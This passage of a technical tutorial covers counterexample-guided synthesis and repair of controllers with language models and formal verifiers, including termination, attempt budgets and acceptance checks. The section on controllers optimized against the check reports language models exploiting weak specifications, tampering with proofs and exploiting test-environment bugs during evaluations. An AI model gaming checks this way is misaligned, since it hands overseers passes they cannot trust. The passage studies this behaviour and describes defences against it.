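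These results differ so much between tasks that a team should measure the benefit on its own controllers. It can start by generating one controller for each task and setting aside those that pass. Each failed task then goes through three separate loops:

1. The language model receives the original prompt again, unchanged.
2. It receives its earlier controllers and learns only that they failed.
3. It also receives the counterexamples.

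All three loops should use the same language model, temperature and maximum number of attempts, and the team should record how many tokens each loop uses. If the loop with counterexamples does best, a fourth loop can test whether their content matters by giving the model a run that violates the same specification but comes from a different controller. If the model improves just as much with that run, it isn't using the details of the actual counterexample.

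The original prompt, which serves as the control, needs the same supporting instructions as the repair prompts. If they define the specification or ask for an analysis, it should too. It must also explain the output format, because a control without that explanation would do worse for a reason unrelated to counterexamples. In the regular-expression study, a prompt with counterexamples but no syntax instructions solved only 14.3 percent of the easiest group tested, and adding those instructions raised this to 71.4 percent.

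The useful comparison is between the tasks that only one loop solved. Suppose 12 tasks are solved only with counterexamples and 3 only with fresh attempts. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this favourable to counterexamples would happen by chance about 2 percent of the time. A split of 8 to 7 would give no reason to prefer either method.

If counterexamples don't help, the team can try readable variable names and grouped runs. If those changes don't work either, fresh attempts may be the better choice, since they cost less and can run in parallel. The team should repeat the test when it changes language models, because GPT-5.4 at its highest setting needed only random strings to solve most of the regular expressions for which gpt-oss-120b had needed counterexamples.

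## When the loop ends and when it does not

Whether a solver or a language model proposes the controllers, a team has to decide how long to let its loop run. Some loops are certain to end, but others can run forever even when a correct controller exists and every part works as designed.

### A finite list of candidates

Suppose a CEGIS learner has n candidate controllers. Write Cᵢ for the set of controllers that handle the first i counterexamples, so that C₀ contains all n. Each new counterexample removes the controller that failed on it, and perhaps others:

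|Cᵢ₊₁| ≤ |Cᵢ| − 1

After at most n rejections, no candidates remain, so the loop ends with either a controller that passed or a proof that none of the n candidates works.

This proof requires every check to finish and the learner to keep all its counterexamples. If the learner drops one to save memory, it can propose a rejected controller again, and the loop can repeat forever.

The loop must also end if the list of inputs is finite. Each candidate handles all the stored inputs, so each counterexample must be an input that isn't stored yet, and m inputs allow at most m counterexamples.

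These limits can be far too large to be useful. An automaton with five states, four possible observations and three actions has 20 table entries with 15 possible values each, which gives 15²⁰ possible controllers, or about 3 × 10²³. The loop is practical only if a typical counterexample removes a large share of them. If each counterexample removed half of the remaining controllers, 79 counterexamples would be enough.

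### The fewest examples that will do

Jha and Seshia give a lower limit for problems with exactly one correct program. It uses labelled examples, which are inputs together with the right response. For each program c in a class C, take the smallest set T of labelled examples that rules out every other program. The teaching dimension is the size of this set for the program that needs the most examples:

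TD(C) = max over c (min |T|)

Suppose a vehicle must brake when an obstacle is nearer than t metres, where t is a whole number. Two examples, braking at 29 metres and not braking at 30, are enough to establish that t is 30. The teaching dimension is 2, however many values t can take. Suppose instead that there are 21 programs, one that never brakes and 20 that each brake at just one of 20 junctions, with no two braking at the same one. To single out the program that never brakes, a teacher has to give an example for every junction, because each example rules out only one other program. The teaching dimension is 20, the highest possible for 21 programs.

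Jha and Seshia conclude that the loop needs at least as many examples as the teaching dimension. This bound holds if the examples alone must identify the program, but the loop may end much sooner if the verifier can confirm a correct guess. In the junction example, the learner can first guess the program that never brakes. If that is wrong, the verifier returns the one junction where the correct program brakes, and the next guess is right, so the learner never needs more than one counterexample. The bound also doesn't apply when several controllers are correct, as in the earlier search for a gain.

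### Infinitely many candidates

For infinite classes, Jha and Seshia study a learner that has to identify a set of permitted behaviours. It receives a stream of permitted behaviours that eventually includes all of them. It can also receive a counterexample when its current guess permits something forbidden. The learner succeeds if it eventually reaches the right guess and never changes it, even if it can't determine that it has done so.

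The results depend on which counterexamples the verifier returns and on whether the learner can store everything it has received:

| Counterexamples the verifier returns | Compared with any counterexample, unlimited memory | Compared with any counterexample, limited memory |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest | Equally powerful | Equally powerful |
| Only those below a fixed size | Weaker | Weaker |
| Only those smaller than a permitted behaviour already seen | Weaker | Each can learn classes that the other can't |

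The bottom row resembles an engineer who simulates a design only for as long as its longest known good run.

Receiving the smallest counterexample doesn't let the learner identify anything more, because it can find the smallest one from any other. If the behaviours are numbered and the verifier returns number c, the learner can propose each lower-numbered behaviour on its own, in order, until the verifier rejects one. This can take up to c more checks, so the result is about what the learner can identify, not how quickly.

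To see why the other restrictions matter, suppose a machine either has a limit on how many cycles it may run between services or has no limit. After seeing permitted runs of up to 50 cycles, the learner can't tell which. If it guesses "no limit" and is wrong, an unrestricted verifier returns a forbidden run, such as 73 cycles. The learner then knows that there is a limit and can guess the longest permitted run it has seen, which will eventually be right. A verifier that searches only up to 1,000 cycles can't distinguish a limit of 2,000 from no limit. A verifier that returns only runs shorter than a permitted one never returns anything here, because every forbidden run is longer than every permitted run. (Jha and Seshia's own examples for these two restrictions are simpler, but a learner could solve them from the permitted behaviours alone.)

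With limited memory, however, the learner can use the last kind of verifier to recover information it no longer stores. The learner proposes a behaviour already known to be forbidden, and the verifier rejects it only if a larger permitted behaviour has already appeared. The learner tries larger and larger forbidden behaviours to find how large the permitted ones have been so far, and then tests the smaller behaviours one at a time. A language model with a limited prompt also loses early examples, but a program can keep them in a file.

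### Getting closer without arriving

An infinite loop needs nothing more complicated than the earlier gain example, x⁺ = ax − kx, with a anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose each step must now leave at most half of the error:

|a − k| ≤ 0.5 for every a in [0.5, 1.5]

Setting a = 1.5 requires k to be at least 1, and a = 0.5 requires it to be at most 1, so only k = 1 works. Now k can be any non-negative real number instead of one of 21 values. The learner proposes the smallest gain k that handles all the stored counterexamples, and the verifier returns the midpoint of the values of a that fail.

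| Gain tried | Values of a that fail | Counterexample | Next gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | above 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | above 1.25 | 1.375 | 0.875 |
| 0.875 | above 1.375 | 1.4375 | 0.9375 |

For any gain k below 1, the failing values lie between k + 0.5 and 1.5. Their midpoint is 1 + k/2, which requires a gain of at least 0.5 + k/2. Each round therefore halves the distance to 1, and after n counterexamples

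kₙ = 1 − 1/2ⁿ

The proposed gain k never equals 1. Every counterexample is genuine and no rejected gain returns, but there are infinitely many gains to reject. If the verifier instead returned the worst value, a = 1.5, the learner would immediately propose k = 1 and the loop would end.

Rounding the gain would also end the loop. If the controller stores its gain with 16 binary digits after the point, there are only finitely many gains up to 1, and the loop reaches 1 after 17 counterexamples.

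Even with a looser requirement, the learner needs to leave a margin for the loop to end. With a limit of 0.51, every gain from 0.99 to 1.01 works, but the same learner approaches 0.99 without reaching it. If it adds 0.005 to the smallest gain that handles the stored counterexamples, the gains are again 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and the seventh counterexample leads to 0.992, which passes.

### Repairing neural networks

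In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) examine when a similar loop ends. The loop starts with a trained network that violates its specification on some inputs. Each revision must meet the specification on every counterexample found so far while keeping performance as high as possible.

| What the loop repairs | Counterexample returned | Does the loop always end? |
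|---|---|---|
| Linear model, inputs in a bounded region with flat sides | The worst | Yes |
| Single neuron, each input within a fixed range | The worst, taken at a corner | Yes |
| Neural network, bounded inputs | The worst | Unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded inputs | The worst | Not always |
| Any of these, even a linear model | Any | Not always |

The first two rows assume linear requirements. The worst violation is then always at a corner of the input region (or, for a single neuron, can always be found at one). There are finitely many corners, and the repaired network already meets the requirements at the stored ones. If the worst input is a stored corner, no violation is left and the loop ends. In the gain example, the corners are a = 0.5 and a = 1.5, so a verifier that returns the worst value can reject at most two gains.

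With unbounded inputs, even the worst counterexamples can lead the loop away from the solution. In one example, the network has a single adjustable number θ. When θ is positive, the worst violations are at inputs of θ or more. If the verifier returns an input x, the learner has to raise θ to at least x + 1, and the verifier then returns a larger input. Setting θ to −1 would satisfy the specification, but the learner never reaches that value because the performance measure favours positive ones.

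An example similar to the one with the gain lets the verifier return any counterexample. The number θ must be at least as large as every x between 0 and 1, and the learner picks the smallest value that satisfies the counterexamples so far. If the verifier returns 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, θ approaches 1/2, although the smallest correct value is 1. Shrinking changes in θ therefore don't show that the loop is close to a solution.

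Boetius and colleagues also compared two versions of their verifier, one that stopped at the first counterexample and one that searched for the worst. They used both to repair small networks for tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and avoiding aircraft collisions. Repairs with the worst counterexamples tended to need fewer rounds, but for the digit and aircraft networks the version that stopped early was usually faster overall because each search took less time. They found no practical disadvantage in using arbitrary counterexamples, although some repairs failed with either version.

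A margin may help explain this. The repair program requires the network to pass each stored counterexample by a small amount ε. Suppose moving the input by a distance d changes the network's score by at most Ld, with the same L for every network the learner may propose. If a network passes all the stored inputs by ε but fails on a new one, the new input must be more than ε/L away from each of them. A bounded region has room for only finitely many such inputs, so the loop must end, either with a repaired network or because the learner can't find one. The number of inputs can still be enormous. L may also grow as the program changes the network, so this argument doesn't settle the case Boetius and colleagues leave open.

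For linear models, the loop is unnecessary because a program can impose the requirement at every corner from the start and solve the problem once. Boetius and colleagues did this for models that predict where an entry sits in a sorted database. With a permitted error of 100 places, 72 percent of the models met their specification, compared with 58 and 30 percent for two counterexample loops. The loops were limited to two and five rounds, which may explain some of their failures.

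### Attempts by a language model

A language model may propose a controller that fails on a stored counterexample, so the proof for finite lists doesn't apply. We can instead calculate how long the loop is likely to take.

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants and proving the result with a solver. Each attempt passes the current stage with probability δ. If it fails, the language model tries the same stage again.

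Let E be the average number of attempts for one stage. The language model always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − δ it is back where it started:

E = 1 + (1 − δ)E

This gives E = 1/δ attempts per stage, so four stages take 4/δ attempts on average, which is 13.3 at δ = 0.3 and 5 at δ = 0.8. The probability of failing the same stage n times in a row is (1 − δ)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the process finishes with probability 1.

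The algebra is sound, but it depends on strong assumptions. Every stage must have the same success rate δ, which stays above zero and never changes. Earlier failures must not affect later attempts, and a completed stage must never have to be redone. If three stages have a success rate of 0.9 and one has a rate of 0.1, the expected number of attempts is 3/0.9 + 1/0.1, or about 13.3. Using the average rate of 0.7 would give 4/0.7, or about 5.7.

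Using an average δ also underestimates the number of attempts when tasks differ. If δ is 0.8 for half of the tasks and 0.1 for the rest, the average task needs 22.5 attempts, while the formula with the average δ of 0.45 gives 8.9. Real tasks seem to differ this much. AutoSafeLTL, the system that revises temporal logic formulas, took an average of six rounds when it succeeded. If every task had had a one in six chance of being solved in each round, about 1 percent would have remained unsolved after 25 rounds, but 28 percent did, some because the software crashed.

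Dantas and colleagues report that more than 90,000 trials confirm their result. These trials were simulations that involved no language model or verifier. For each of nine values of δ, a program drew the number of attempts for each of four stages from the distribution that the theory assumes, added them up, and repeated this 10,000 times. The averages matched 4/δ because the program used the theory's assumptions. Dantas and colleagues leave tests with real language models to future work.

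Their formula for the risk of a very long run is also wrong. They bound the probability of needing more than k attempts by a constant times (1 − δ)ᵏ. For δ = 0.9 and k = 6 this comes to about 4 in a million. The process is still unfinished after k attempts if at most three of them succeeded, so the correct probability is

Σ C(k, j) δʲ (1 − δ)ᵏ⁻ʲ, for j from 0 to 3

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j attempts succeed. For the same values this is 1.6 percent, which agrees with the simulated results. An engineer who set a time limit with the printed formula would see far more timeouts than expected.

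### When repairs undo each other

The four-stage calculation leaves out regressions. Suppose a controller has to satisfy two requirements and satisfies neither at first. Each attempt gains a requirement with probability p. When the controller satisfies exactly one, an attempt can also lose it, with probability q. Write E₀ and E₁ for the average number of attempts still needed when the controller satisfies none or one:

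E₀ = 1/p + E₁

E₁ = 1 + qE₀ + (1 − p − q)E₁

Substituting the first equation into the second gives E₁ = 1/p + q/p², and therefore

E₀ = 2/p + q/p²

With p = 0.1 and no regressions, the loop takes 20 attempts on average. With q = 0.5 it takes 70.

More requirements make this much worse. If p and q stay the same at every step, four requirements take 40 attempts without regressions, about 61 with q = 0.05, and 1,940 with q = 0.5. The important quantity is the ratio q/p. When it exceeds 1, meaning a loss is more likely than a gain, each additional requirement multiplies the work.

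Reducing q can therefore help more than improving the language model's repairs. The program can save the best controller so far and discard any revision that breaks a requirement the saved one satisfies. This sets q to zero, and the two-requirement loop goes back to 20 attempts if p stays the same. The loop can get stuck if it can reach a correct controller only by temporarily breaking a satisfied requirement, in which case the program should occasionally start again from scratch.

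### Recognising a stuck loop

A log of every controller and counterexample will often show that a loop has stopped making progress:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The same controller or the same fault comes back | The language model isn't using earlier counterexamples | Test new controllers on the stored counterexamples; start a new conversation or raise the temperature |
| Two violations alternate | Each repair undoes the other, or the requirements conflict | Send both counterexamples together; check whether any controller can satisfy both requirements |
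| The prompt grows every round | The program keeps adding old controllers and runs | Return to the original prompt and add one counterexample for each kind of fault |
| Violations shrink but never disappear | The verifier returns mild counterexamples | Ask for the worst violation and require a small margin |

Dantas and colleagues suggest monitoring the success rate over recent attempts and resetting the conversation or raising the temperature if the rate falls below 0.3. This works poorly within a single loop because, even if the true rate is exactly 0.3, ten attempts will include two or fewer successes 38 percent of the time. The rate averaged over many tasks is a better sign of a change, such as a new version of the language model.

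### Setting a budget

For a single stage, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. To reach 95 percent, n has to be at least

ln 0.05 / ln(1 − δ)

At δ = 0.3 this is 8.4, so the budget is nine attempts. At δ = 0.1 it is 29.

With several stages, a shared budget works better than a separate limit for each. Four stages with nine attempts each could use up to 36 attempts, but all four succeed only 85 percent of the time. A shared budget of 24 attempts raises this to 95 percent, because a stage that finishes quickly leaves more attempts for the others. A shared budget equal to the average number needed, about 13, would stop more than 40 percent of runs too early.

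These figures depend on an estimate of δ from similar tasks, and they assume that the current task is solvable. Suppose that half of a team's tasks have δ = 0.3 and the language model can't solve the rest at all. After nine failures, the probability that the current task is solvable falls from 50 percent to about 4 percent. Another attempt is then unlikely to succeed, and someone should re-examine the counterexamples to see whether the specification or the environment model is at fault.

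## Deciding whether a passing controller can be accepted

When the loop ends with a pass, the verifier has established M ⊗ C ⊨ Φ, meaning that no run of this controller in this environment model violates this specification. This is a strong result because it covers runs nobody thought of trying. For it to carry over to the real robot, the verifier must be free of errors that affect the result, the automaton must match the robot's software, the formulas must express what people want, and the environment model must allow everything that can happen in the real environment.

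Yang and colleagues state the last condition as a theorem in their fine-tuning study. If the environment model captures every transition that the real system allows, a controller that passes the check also satisfies the specification in the real system. If the controller could violate the specification there, the environment model would contain the same run, and the check would have failed. But the theorem doesn't help decide whether an environment model is complete, and almost every useful one omits some real transitions.

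A pass is also harder to examine than a failure, because the verifier returns no run to inspect. Most of the tests below solve this by making the verifier produce one.

### Requirements that ask for too little

LAD-VF, the system that optimizes prompts from verification results, prints this as its example of a traffic rule:

G (pedestrian → F stop)

Yang and colleagues explain the rule as always stopping after the robot observes a pedestrian. Suppose a pedestrian steps out at step 0, and the robot drives on for ten steps and stops at step 11. The rule holds, and it would still hold if the robot drove on for a thousand steps before stopping. One stop satisfies the rule for every earlier sighting, so a robot that ends its trip parked complies however it drove before then.

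Showing someone the ten-step run and asking whether they would accept it would probably reveal the problem. Comparing the formula with the English explanation wouldn't, because neither specifies how soon the robot must stop.

The sample plan printed beside the rule shows what can slip through. (It illustrates the format, and the researchers don't claim that it passed.) At a stop sign with no green light, the plan turns right if there is no car from the left *or* no pedestrian. If there is a pedestrian but no car, it turns. The example rule allows this as long as the robot stops at some later time. A stronger rule is

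G (pedestrian ahead → X stop)

where X means "at the next step". Because the rule applies at every step, the robot has to stay where it is for as long as the pedestrian is ahead. "Ahead" has to cover the robot's braking distance, or the rule will demand stops that the brakes can't deliver.

The stronger rule still accepts a robot that never moves, as any rule about stopping must. Task completion therefore needs its own requirement, with an assumption that the way is clear again and again:

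G F ¬(pedestrian ahead) → F arrived

Here is how five controllers fare, if a pedestrian may appear at any time:

| Controller | Stops eventually | Stops at the next step | Arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores pedestrians and parks on arrival | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Stops for each pedestrian ten steps late | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Never moves | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Stops for the first pedestrian and stays there | Pass | Pass | Fail |
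| Waits while a pedestrian is ahead, then drives on | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The printed rule does not distinguish between any of them. It is only one of 15, though, and the full list in the fine-tuning study also forbids driving straight at a pedestrian. Three rules on that list require the vehicle to move eventually, for example after a green light. But any movement satisfies them, so a vehicle that was supposed to turn left can comply by going straight.

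In practice too, a controller can block bad actions and still not finish the job. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes one on language models that carry out transactions for users. In that study, intercepting most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to the task being completed safely.

### Passes in which nothing was tested

A pass is vacuous if the condition that triggers the requirement never arises. The fine-tuning study has a likely example. After training, the language model wrote a left-turn controller that passed all 15 rules, three of which apply only at a stop sign. The environment model printed for this task has a left-turn light, oncoming cars and pedestrians on the left, but no stop sign. If the verifier used that model as printed, any controller would have passed those three rules, including one that ignores stop signs.

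For a requirement of the form G (a → b), the test is to ask the verifier to prove

G ¬a

If the check confirms that *a* never happens, the earlier pass was vacuous. If the check fails, its counterexample is a run in which *a* happens, and an engineer can read that run to see how the controller responds.

A rule can also go untriggered because the controller behaves well. Another of the 15 rules restricts left turns made without a green left-turn light, and the trained controller never makes such a turn. To tell the two cases apart, the engineer can repeat the test with the controller removed, so that the vehicle may take any action at any time. The verifier will then find a run with such a turn but still none with a stop sign, so only the stop-sign rules need a better environment model.

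Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh published an efficient procedure for detecting vacuous passes in 2001. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now run such checks as a standard step after verification, but nothing equivalent exists for the hand-written scripts that often decide whether a language model has finished a job. In *Vacuity in practice*, however, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues point out that verification engineers don't regard every vacuity as a problem, and that some detection methods make them wait a long time for results they don't care about.

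Part of a formula can be redundant even when its trigger occurs. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the example of a vehicle that must, at some moment in the next 10 seconds, either exceed a speed of 100 or be within 10 seconds of exceeding 80. Any vehicle that exceeds 100 has also exceeded 80, so the condition about 100 adds nothing, and the designer presumably meant something else. A program can detect the redundancy by replacing that condition with "false" and checking whether the original formula implies the altered one.

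Some verifiers have these checks built in. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes how its tool flags assertions that no execution reaches and assertions that are true whatever the program does, such as "x is less than 2 or at least 2".

Another useful check is to run the verifier on the formula "false", which should fail. If it passes, the product automaton has no infinite runs, so every temporal requirement passes too. This can happen when two constraints in the environment model contradict each other.

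### Breaking the controller on purpose

An engineer can test a specification by damaging a controller that passed and verifying it again. If the damaged controller also passes, either the damage is harmless or the specification has a gap.

Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*, developed the idea of changing a system and repeating the verification to find out which parts mattered to its success. *Attention-based Coverage Metrics* explains that typical changes flip a signal or fix it at 0 or 1. *Sanity checks in formal verification* argues that this is essentially the same technique as vacuity checking, since both repeat the verification on an altered input. Tomb and Joshi (2025), in *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, extended the idea from model checking to proofs about ordinary programs. They count a piece of code as uncovered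 if it could be replaced with anything without making the proof fail.

For the road-crossing controller, such a test can reveal that the environment model leaves out the effect of looking. If an engineer deletes the step of looking both ways, the controller should still pass, because the model lets it observe cars whether or not it has looked. A real robot that has to turn its camera would need a model in which looking affects whether it can observe cars. The original pass did not reveal this.

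Each damaged controller has to be verified separately, so it makes sense to choose faults that would matter, such as dropping a check, making it too early, acting one step late, or never moving. The proportion that the verifier rejects depends on which faults the engineer chose, so rejecting 18 out of 20 means little, but the two that it accepted are worth examining.

### A crossing that takes no time

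The same road example treats crossing as a single step. Suppose the road is 8 metres wide and the robot moves at 1.2 metres per second. Crossing takes 6.7 seconds, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 93 metres in that time. If the robot's sensor reaches only 60 metres, a car just out of range is about 4.3 seconds away, so the robot can set off when the road appears empty and still be crossing when the car arrives.

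None of this can happen in the environment model, where it is enough that no car is coming at the start.

A more realistic environment model would use one step per second and let the robot spend seven steps on the road. The controller that passed before would fail a rule against being on the road during red, because the light can change while the robot is crossing. Repairing the controller wouldn't help if the green phase could end at any second. The engineer would have to assume, for instance, that green lasts at least ten seconds, and use a controller that records when the light turned green and starts crossing only in the first two seconds.

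To find such gaps, a team can record the robot in the field and check each recorded change against the environment model. A single change that the model rules out shows that the theorem doesn't apply, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it does. If 300 independent crossings show no discrepancy, the true rate could still be about 1 percent, because an event with a 1 percent chance per crossing fails to occur in 300 crossings about 5 percent of the time. Crossings recorded in dry weather also don't show whether the model is accurate in snow.

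*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare measurement of this kind of gap, for software rather than robots. A language model had to fix a fault in a real Python project, write a separate, smaller program that captured the required behaviour, and prove that program correct. When training on this combined task began, the model had already learned from the verifier how to write such programs. The verifier accepted the smaller program in 76.1 percent of attempts at that stage, but the fix passed the project's own tests in only 59.6 percent. So in at least 16.5 percent of attempts, the verifier accepted the program but the fix failed the tests.

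### When the search finds nothing

Sometimes the verifier has only failed to find a counterexample within its limits, which doesn't prove that none exists. Suppose the crossing robot counts the seconds since the light turned green with an eight-bit counter, which goes from 255 back to 0. On a quiet night, the light stays green for over four minutes, so the counter returns to 0. The controller then treats the light as newly green, and the robot sets off just before the light turns red. The shortest counterexample is more than 256 steps long, so a search limited to 100 steps won't find one.

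For safety properties, a long enough search that finds no violation is a proof. The shortest route to any state never visits the same state twice, so if the product automaton has N states, every reachable state is at most N − 1 steps from the start. The road example has at most 30 states, so 29 steps are enough. Adding the eight-bit counter could raise the number to 7,680 states.

Falsifiers, which look for violations by simulation or guided search, have a similar weakness. If one starting state in a million leads to a violation, 100,000 random simulations will find no violation about 90 percent of the time. A guided search may do much better, but it may also find none because it started in the wrong places. The record should therefore describe the search result, such as "no counterexample within 100 steps", and use "verified" only for results with a proof.

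### Controllers optimized against the check

A gap in the specification is more dangerous when a program generates many candidates and keeps whichever one passes. Hundreds of attempts are much more likely than one engineer's single design to include a controller that passes only because of the gap. Training a language model on the verifier's results then teaches it to keep producing such controllers.

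In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded a language model for programs that passed the verifier built into the programming language Dafny. The reward on new tasks rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent. When he inspected the model's answers to five of these tasks, he found short programs that exploited weak specifications. One task required only that the result be at least zero, and the program returned zero. In another, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the program called it.

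Tan then had another language model rate the tasks, and kept 1,149 of 2,334 from a wider collection. Training on these reached only 24.7 percent at its best and ended at 9.7 percent. The filter also removed easy tasks, so the difference doesn't show how much of the 58.1 percent came from exploiting weak specifications. (The abstract reports a later improvement from 9.7 to 31.1 percent, but the higher figure seems to come from a larger language model with up to four attempts per task, which itself started at 5.4 percent.)

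In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), researchers inspected five randomly chosen successes for each programming language and data source. Roughly 9 percent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 percent were poor translations of the original task. So about a quarter of these accepted programs met a specification that didn't match what people wanted, without any tampering.

Tampering is a separate problem. Ma and colleagues describe language models that get proofs accepted by weakening what the program must guarantee, excluding difficult inputs, or adding an assumption that the verifier accepts without proof. They use an audit that overrules the verifier. It compares each submitted program's specification with the original and searches for statements that make the verifier accept something unproved. A program that passes by changing the specification scores lower than an incomplete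 proof with no tampering, and one that assumes its conclusion scores lower still. Tan also penalised both kinds of tampering. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), people checked whether the language model had altered the code or its requirements in a way that changed the intended behaviour.

This kind of audit would not have caught Tan's program that returned zero, because the specification was weak from the start and nobody had altered it. Comparing texts protects a good specification against unnoticed changes, but only tests like those above can show whether the specification is good.

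How a team counts suspicious passes can also determine its headline result. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reported in June on OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol. It was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a language model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows.

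| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The tasks were general software work with no formal specification, so the result doesn't tell us how often GPT-5.6 Sol would tamper with a proof. Still, it shows that a pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many passes were suspect and how the evaluators treated them.

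### Requirements the loop never receives

Ma and colleagues also hide some of their checks from the language model. When the task is to write a proof for an existing program, they take intermediate facts from a reference proof and test whether the model's proof establishes them. A team building a controller can similarly hold back a few requirements and check them only at the end. For the crossing robot, one might be that it never stops in the middle of the road. A controller fitted to the exact wording of the visible rules may fail this check, even though one that serves their purpose has a fair chance of passing.

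Withheld requirements become less useful the more they are used. Suppose a faulty controller has a 10 percent chance of passing them. If the team submits 20 faulty controllers and their chances are independent, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will pass, so the team should count its submissions. Once the team has sent a failure back to the refinement loop, the requirement that failed is no longer withheld, and the team needs a new one.

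The translation of rules into formulas also needs independent checking, especially if a language model did it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* concludes that such translations are usually correct in syntax but much less often in meaning. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) found that every language model tested wrote some specifications that let an incorrect program pass, although other failures were far more common. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), some specifications accepted wrong answers, such as pairs of numbers with a common factor when the task required pairs without one.

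The check works best if a person who hasn't seen the formulas writes their own version from the original rules. A program can then search for runs on which the two versions give different results. Even if there are none, both versions may share a mistake that was already in the English rules, as with the rule about stopping for pedestrians, so people should also judge example runs.

### An acceptance checklist

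Old counterexamples are worth rerunning after a full verification if the specification or the environment model has changed, because the final verification may no longer count a dangerous run as a violation. If only the controller has changed, rerunning them is unnecessary.

| Check | What the team does | What blocks acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen specification | Keeps the formulas, assumptions and environment model where the loop can't edit them, and compares them before the final verification | Any difference that nobody with the authority to do so has approved |
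| Old counterexamples | Replays the environment's part of each one against the final controller | A failure reproduced on the real system that the environment model now excludes or the specification now permits |
| Withheld requirements | Verifies them once the loop has finished, and counts the submissions | A violation, or so many submissions that a pass could be luck |
| Independent translation | Has the rules translated again, and shows people the runs on which the versions differ | A run that the formulas accept and the people responsible for the rule do not |
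| Field tests | Compares recorded runs with the environment model, including bad weather and worn equipment | A recorded change that the environment model doesn't allow |
| Recorded changes | Logs every revision with its reason, its author and the counterexample behind it | A revision that nobody can explain |

The team should also state the conditions under which it accepts the controller. For the crossing robot, these might be roads up to 8 metres wide, cars travelling at up to 50 kilometres per hour, a sensor range of at least 100 metres and lights that stay green for at least ten seconds. If the city shortens the green phase to six seconds, the team has to verify the controller again, even though it hasn't changed.
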